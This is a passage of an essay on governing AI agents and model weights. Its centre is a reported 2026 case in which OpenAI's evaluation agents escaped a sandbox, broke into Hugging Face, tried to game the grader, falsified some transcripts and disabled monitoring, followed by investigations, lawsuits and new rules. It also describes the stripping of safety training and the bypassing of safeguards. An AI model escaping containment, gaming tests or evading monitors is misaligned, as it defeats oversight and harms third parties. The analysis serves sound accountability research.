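Even a same-day review is too slow for an AI agent that opens records quickly. The employees who received an email committed an average of 1.02 violations, so a warning on the same night was soon enough. An agent that opened one record a second from eight in the morning would have opened 57,600 by the time the warning went out at midnight. If it had also sent those records to a stranger, switching it off then would not get them back.

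The hospital therefore has to limit the agent in advance, as the shop did with refunds. For example, it could let the agent open only the records of patients with appointments that day. If an agent only proposes appointment times, the hospital can rely more on the log, because staff can cancel a bad appointment.

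## OpenAI and Hugging Face: accountability after containment failed

When OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, it ran them as agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access. In July 2026 the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had relied mainly on the sandbox to enforce its rules on the agents, so the rules failed along with it. People could still investigate what had happened and try to hold OpenAI accountable.

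### The break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. It had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet, shared what they learned with one another, and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

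The agents took little from Hugging Face's customers, considering how far they got. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests. The agents also gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had answers that OpenAI's automatic grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had obtained those answers.

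### Matching two sets of records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on or who was operating them.

Some of Hugging Face's best evidence came from a machine elsewhere on the internet that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting the intrusion. By comparing these with its own platform's logs, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

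Hugging Face used AI to read the logs and finished in hours work that it would normally expect to take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Safeguards intended to improve security therefore hindered the effort to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

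OpenAI had far more detailed records of the same events but did not realize it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems led OpenAI's staff to an outside account where the agents had stored files. OpenAI describes in its technical report how the two companies then connected these files to the break-in. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July.

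Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name without any help. But OpenAI could have disputed a connection based on one name much more easily than one based on matching credentials.

The two companies also had different evidence about the agents' motives. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but had to infer why. It concluded that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's first announcement gave the same explanation. But OpenAI's transcripts contain the reasoning that each agent wrote down as it worked, and outside researchers who studied them concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the tests were graded. The motive doesn't change the harm to Hugging Face, but anyone who wants to prevent another break-in needs to know it.

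### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed all of this only gradually. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before, saying OpenAI was still investigating. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. On 29 July it agreed to let in researchers from two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

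METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Three researchers came for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice because they had pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged without permission. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

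OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They agreed to leave out how far the security breach had gone, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well the company had investigated. OpenAI chose a period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs of trouble in May and the days up to 19 July in which agents broke into OpenAI's own research computers. The researchers couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

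OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the researchers' confidential report to the company had contained more than 100. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR stood by those conclusions, but admitted in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting decisions. Readers have to take METR's word that nothing else important was removed and that its conclusions are sound, although a group trying to hide a compromise would be unlikely to disclose one.

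Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early graph and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case, it described a change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they doubted that they would have noticed if it had lied.

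They had better evidence that the records were nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents had done there. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. OpenAI wrote that no attempt at falsification it had seen affected the logs its monitors read.

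Other gaps left the researchers dependent on OpenAI's word. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal service on 6 July, it wiped an earlier set of the agents' messages, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured them they were missing nothing critical. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the later messages before OpenAI copied them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered anything important, but could not rule it out. A tamper-evident log, with a copy somewhere the agents could not reach, would have shown whether they had.

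The main findings are still fairly well supported, because Hugging Face's logs independently record the attack and its dates. The accounts of what particular agents were thinking deserve more caution, since in many cases only an AI model had read the whole transcript.

### The argument over the terms

OpenAI and METR both published on 26 August. Soon afterwards, The Indian Express carried a New York Times article with reactions to the investigation, including some from people who had taken part.

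Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said it had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that trade secrets made closer inspection impossible. She pointed out that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that build them also have intellectual property to protect.

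OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent. METR largely agreed, calling OpenAI's staff forthcoming and noting that the company had handed over more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still going on. Neither side mentioned a law that required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and a harsher response might lead the next developer to refuse it.

The critics' best evidence about time came from Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers. She said her team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood some of the most important ideas only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first offered, the researchers would have published a much poorer account. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but an investigation shouldn't depend on its subject agreeing to more time.

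The critics are also right about scope. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the period METR had to leave out, but in less depth. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI had brought them in to help with its response. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the break-in there, which Shlegeris considers the most serious part of the incident.

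### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

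Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems to have been more serious. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and people read the alert and correctly identified its source. But the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it was important, and the company had no clear rule about who must stop a test. A more secure sandbox would have helped, and so would making an employee responsible for switching off the existing one.

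OpenAI believes the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, and they may work less well against a different kind of incident.

Other incidents left traces that nobody examined for weeks. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without authorisation. It opened private files as well as public ones, but the Australian authorities said that it had not reached anyone's personal data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion only on 11 August, in a review of its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

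After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own evaluations and found that Claude models had also broken into outside systems, in incidents that The Indian Express describes as smaller in scale. Anthropic had held the transcripts since the tests took place, but they contributed nothing to governing the models until someone read them, because the company could not warn the owners of those systems or change how it ran its tests before then.

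The order of events also supports disclosure. By late July, Anthropic had learned from a competitor that there was something to look for, though it had no new evidence about its own models.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI made its first changes without any order from a court or regulator. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It was also cutting higher-risk work off from the internet and extending its automatic monitoring to all tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. After one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

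These rules had an early test on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to Mediafax, the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI also found earlier cases that its system had rated as less serious than they were. Some reviewers had assumed that if an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, it hadn't escaped. Detection was much better than in the summer, when agents were outside containment for days, but the company was still slow to act on what it detected.

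OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models until 1 October. When it resumed, it cut them off from the live internet. They now train on stored copies of web pages and in simulated online environments. Anthropic had started to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

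Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that fully separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, and he doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. But OpenAI's experience since July suggests that partial separation is weak. The company had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, then set its own agents to attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

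OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, sets out the rules now in force. Frontier training has no live internet access, teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out, and a model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and another before release. OpenAI said in its August report that it was also developing tools to halt tests quickly across the company, which would shorten delays like the one in September if somebody gives the order promptly. OpenAI wrote all these rules for itself and will also decide when to relax them, since it has said that it will keep the internet blocked until it considers its safeguards adequate.

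### States and Congress

Governments have been slower, and so far none has imposed a penalty. In August, 15 US states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, wrongly describes the research model as one that OpenAI had "released", which shows how little outsiders understood at that point.

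In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for information, and on 16 November he sued the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms a community. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack a predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

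The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic's agents had also escaped, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI carried on despite its own warnings.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it can prove. Bonta cites OpenAI's own count in the complaint, by which agents escaped the company's control on more than 80 occasions in tests. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Even so, a court order to change its practices would probably affect OpenAI more than the fine. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

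In early August, Schneier asked why nobody had charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the sandbox. A prosecutor might show that the company was reckless, but would struggle to show that it intended to break into Hugging Face.

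Some members of Congress want new laws. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told the New York Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies aren't required to report such incidents. He wants to make reporting mandatory. He is co-sponsoring one bill, the FRONTIER Act, and has asked to co-sponsor another, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

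### How much depended on OpenAI

The incident supports a narrow version of Gentile's "cannot". OpenAI required its agents to stay in the sandbox and work separately, and it relied on software to enforce those rules. Once the agents had defeated the software, nobody at the company was governing them. They attacked Hugging Face for more than two days before Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut them off.

OpenAI remained subject to governance after the sandbox failed. Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, investigated the company, outside researchers examined its records, California sued it, and it changed how it trains its models. None of this required the sandbox to hold, and much of California's case was based on the breach.

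But how much outsiders learned depended on the source. The attack on Hugging Face would have become public even if OpenAI had kept silent, because Hugging Face noticed it, kept its own logs and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Most of the other cases did not come to light that way. The public count of more than 80 comes from OpenAI, and an organisation with weaker monitoring than Hugging Face might never have discovered its intruder. By September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had bypassed controls or otherwise affected their systems. Bonta complains in the lawsuit that the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough. By then he had a subpoena and could demand records, but he could obtain only those that existed.

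These records might not have existed. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs during an attack, from a machine it did not own. OpenAI's records survived, although agents had administrator access to some of the systems that held them. In October, as the lawsuit notes, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so a later investigation may have fewer records to examine. Accountability here depends on keeping the records secure, as it did with the hospital's log.

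Voluntary disclosure also has a weakness. California's complaint uses facts OpenAI had reported about itself, including the count of more than 80 incidents. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say less, or to avoid searching old transcripts. METR had a similar worry while drafting its report.

A legal duty to report would make it riskier for a company to stay silent, but it would apply only to what the company had already found. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the break-in at the Australian portal and another 30 days to tell the government. A deadline that started at discovery could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, the law would also have to require developers to review their agents' logs while the agents can still be stopped.

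## Model weights: guarded, stolen and published

OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw their models because they controlled the computers that held the weights. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Someone might steal a copy, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In either case, governing the developer is no longer enough to govern the model.

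### Why theft might end governance

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights skips all of that. They still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, or general structure, which they might work out from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words.

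When someone steals a model's weights, the developer still has the original, but nobody can take the stolen copy back because the thief can make as many more as they like. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The thief can also get rid of the safeguards. Filters and monitoring programs run on the developer's servers, so the thief leaves them behind. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but further training can undo it. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes how his research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Rules for the developer don't constrain the thief, who has signed no terms of service and reports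 to no regulator. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model would probably be less careful with it than the company that built it.

This argument is right about the developer. Once a thief has a copy, nobody at the company can see what that copy does, switch it off or decide who uses it. Governments lose less, since they can prosecute a thief they can find, and a court can punish a business that openly uses a stolen model. But the attackers most able to steal weights include foreign intelligence services, which are usually beyond the reach of the courts. How far the copy spreads also matters, since an intelligence service has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, whereas weights posted online are available to everybody. The developer still controls its own copy, but its safeguards achieve less when someone it refuses can use a different copy.

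### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. It proposed security measures for each level that add to those of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Access control, an access log, multifactor authentication |
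| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storing weights only on servers, logging all sensitive interactions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware protection for the logs, four layers |
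| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

A level therefore specifies which attackers a system is secure against, which Gentile's "not secure" leaves out. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, and they don't guarantee that a system reaches a given level. A company could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal gang. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another. If an engineer leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal that copy however well the first is guarded.

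The hardware limit in SL4 relies on the large size of leading models' weights. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte leave each second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them over the network. The developer could still send out roughly 170,000 words of text a second. If a popular service needed 100 megabytes a second, the same theft would take less than six hours, leaving the security team much less time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

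They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, so people are still working out what SL5 requires.

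Most large developers at least promise to protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements shared by 12 companies' safety policies. It is harder to establish how well the companies protect their weights. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart gave a similar estimate in her talk *Security*, where she said that the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and that companies don't state their level publicly. The most recent assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, dates from a few weeks after the unauthorised use of Mythos became public in April 2026, and puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. By then, Anthropic had also adopted an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run, and had limited outgoing data, though through its network rather than hardware.

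Outsiders made all of these estimates, and the latest may be too high because it predates the discovery that OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to some of the company's internal services. SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a company's own model could become one.

If the estimates are roughly right, no leading developer can reliably keep out a determined intelligence service of a major power. Yet Anthropic still controlled its models in June, when it switched them off after the US government gave it an order about them. Gentile's "cannot" is therefore too strong if taken literally, because, given these estimates, it would mean that nobody governs the most advanced models. A developer controls a vulnerable model until someone steals it, but the developer may not know when that has happened. According to RAND, most advanced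 and persistent intruders stay hidden for years, so a company might be governing what it wrongly believes is the only copy.

### Security and the race to build better models

The forum post *Hot Take* questions whether better protection for weights would make AI safer. It compares two extremes, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI advanced enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, so AGI would arrive only if a rich group wanted to give it to the world. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so all would have a strong incentive to race.

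Suppose a lead in AI is worth $100 billion to a company that keeps it, but only $20 billion if a rival soon steals the model. If the chance of theft is 90%, winning the lead is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = $28 billion on average. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, winning is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = $92 billion, so the company can justify spending more than three times as much to win. Security also makes losing worse, because the loser is less likely to catch up by theft.

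The post's reasoning predicts little investment while security is weak but, as the post itself points out, OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, with its weights probably secured to about SL3. The investors may have thought theft unlikely, or not very costly. A thief can't easily sell a stolen model openly, most customers would stay with the original, and a better model will replace it before long. If so, fear of theft isn't holding investment back, and somewhat better security would not increase it much. The post's reasoning is more convincing for governments, which may care less about sales than about whether a rival gets the same weapon.

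In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim argued that protecting developers from theft could reduce competitive pressure and make it harder for incautious groups to build AGI. Presumably, a leading developer that doesn't expect its model to be stolen soon can spend a few extra months on testing, but the protection helps in this way only if the developer uses the time for that.

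Security could both make developers race harder for a lead and let the winner slow down once it has one. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. But the calculation exaggerates the first effect, because guarding the weights doesn't make a lead safe. RAND found in a later report that the insights behind a model are harder to protect than its weights because they are spread so widely, and competitors can also learn from a model's answers through distillation. *Hot Take* concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. Misuse seems reason enough to secure models that can help criminals break into computers.

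Racing can also weaken security. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of a company's AI budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that the research might take five years. A company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he expected governments would have to help.

### Power for whoever holds the weights

A company that guards its weights well decides who may use a very capable model. Anthropic, for example, chose the members of Project Glasswing, and CISA was not among the first members. Some of RAND's measures would make such a company harder for outsiders to examine. At SL4, it would keep details of its security secret, vet its investors and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. It could also cite security as a reason to turn away an auditor.

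Weak security would be a poor way to fix this, because it would share the model with whoever is best at breaking in, mainly intelligence services and skilled criminals, and the public would still have no say. Some security measures also restrain powerful people inside the company. For example, SL3 requires more than one person to authorise certain sensitive interactions with the weights, which makes it harder for an executive to take a copy unnoticed. But the company's leaders can still agree among themselves to use the model however they like, because they write the policy that the security enforces.

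Good security therefore makes a model easier for its owner to govern. It helps the public govern the model only if public institutions can give the owner orders and check whether it has followed them. In June the government could do this, and guarded weights made its order effective because it had to deal with only one company and there were no other known copies. But stronger protection for OpenAI's weights would not have helped METR's researchers, who depended on the company for access to its records.

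### What developers give up by publishing

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes closed models, which people can use only through an interface the developer controls, from open-weight models, which anyone may download, run, modify and inspect. The developer of an open-weight model deliberately gives up confidentiality, so protecting a particular copy is pointless, as RAND noted.

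The decision to publish a model's weights is the developer's last chance to control who has the model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, though they add that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result fits Ladish's experience with Llama 2.

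If Z.ai now finds a dangerous flaw in GLM-5.3, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. It receives no logs from copies on other people's computers, so it can't trace misuse as Anthropic does with its hosted models. It also can't stop anyone from using the model. It keeps some legal rights, because a developer can attach a licence to its weights and sue companies that breach it, though criminals can ignore the licence. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

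People who use a model can benefit from the fact that published weights can't be recalled. A company that has downloaded the weights can't lose its model overnight the way Anthropic's customers did in June. Publishing gives up confidentiality but improves availability, and both are part of the definition of security.

Published models also limit what guarding other models can achieve. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer that restricts a model like Mythos therefore probably gives defenders months to prepare before a similar model is available for download.

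### What governments can still do, and what outsiders gain

Governing an open-weight model means governing the people who run it. A court can hold a business liable when its chatbot harms a customer, whoever trained the model. A government can require the companies that rent out computers to keep logs and to cut off customers who break the law. It can also refuse to buy products that contain a certain model and restrict sales of the chips needed for large-scale use. These measures work best against organisations that authorities can easily identify and find, and it is much harder to reach someone who runs a model on their own machine and hides what they do with it.

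Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine it without asking its developer. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, finished assessing Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

Testers don't always need the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights were not yet due for release. But with the weights, researchers can study the model's internal workings, find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. A developer also can't cut off their access, which OpenAI had done with its research model before METR's visit.

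Outsiders who inspect a model learn much less about the company that made it than about the model itself. The weights don't include the training data, the developer's emails or its record of internal warnings. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns what the company knew and when, and outsiders could not have learned that from published weights.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had spent seven months on the investigation, with three companies as case studies. Most of the details come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026):

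- **Airbnb** runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.
- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run.

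Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or held a contract with one, so Alibaba has no customer account to close or monitor. This also gives Airbnb some protection, since its guests' messages need not go to Alibaba.

Nobody knows how common such use is. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, but one download can serve millions of people or nobody. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models. In August, 60% of the American requests it handled, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter can't count the models that companies run on their own computers. The main attraction is price, since American models cost up to 30 times as much per token through an online service.

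The chairmen compare the situation to the spread of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can adapt and rename a copy and build it into another product. Composer 2 is evidence for this. The comparison is weaker on the difficulty of removal. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

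The report makes 12 recommendations. It proposes that the government:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
- stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports
- create a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
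- test Chinese models systematically
- help American developers build competitive open-weight models.

None of these measures would recall a copy. The bans apply to organisations that the government can identify and that want its money or permission, so they can work even when the weights are public. But enforcing them requires reliable information about what those organisations run. A contractor that buys a renamed model may not know where it came from, or may know and prefer not to say. The bill of materials is therefore probably the most important of these proposals for governance, though, like an audit log, it depends on honest records.

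Public scrutiny may already have had some effect. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No law required this, although Cursor promised only to explore the change.

Uren agrees with the plan for American models but finds the report vague about the risks to companies that use Chinese ones. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss problems, but he thinks that is true of any AI system. It gives one concrete example, citing researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company can test for that, but only if it thinks to include such topics. The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery expects companies to ignore security problems to save money, as he told Smalley (2026) in *US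 companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. But DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' answers and proposed actions as untrusted, as the shop with the refund limit does.

The recommendations would do little to stop people from using open-weight models to commit crimes. The chairmen describe attacks this autumn on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions by an intruder who reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for American contractors would not have stopped that intruder. An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but criminals could download it too, and its developer could not recall it either.

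### Checking a published model for tampering

Publishing a model's weights ends their confidentiality but not necessarily their integrity. DoorDash checks its model files with cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints for the files. Anyone who downloads a model can compare its hash with the one the developer published, and will notice if an attacker has changed the weights. DoorDash also accepts only secure file formats. Some other formats can contain programs that run when someone opens the file.

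As with a log, the comparison works only if the attacker could not also replace the published fingerprint. A match also does not show whether the original is safe. If the developer trained a model to write insecure code in certain situations, every exact copy will do the same and pass the check.

Hashes don't help trace modified models, either. When Anysphere trained Moonshot's model further, it changed the weights and therefore the hash. Comparing the two hashes would show that the files differ, but not that one came from the other. The House report's bill of materials would have to record that.

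RAND's study concerns theft and leaves out integrity. A hardware limit that takes a thief 23 days to get around does not prevent an intruder from altering the weights in place. At SL3, the developer regularly compares its systems with a trusted reference copy, so its staff would detect some of these changes. Customers can't make that comparison because they never see the file, so they have to trust the developer that today's model is the one outside testers examined last month. A company that downloaded an open-weight model can check this for itself.

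## Services that keep no customer records: security that limits oversight

A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model can keep its conversations private. Customers of a hosted model have to send all their prompts to the provider, and many want assurance that the provider will not keep or read them. They want security against the provider, but the provider also does much of the governing by watching for misuse, closing accounts and helping investigators. Services that keep no customer records are therefore a hard test of the claim that secure systems are easier to govern.

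### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes this arrangement, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar commitment to eligible business customers.

Customers want providers to keep no records of their conversations because a thief who broke into a provider's storage could read many companies' confidential papers at once. Someone suing the provider can also ask a court to make it hand the records over. Many businesses have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and if a provider stores such material, those businesses may have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

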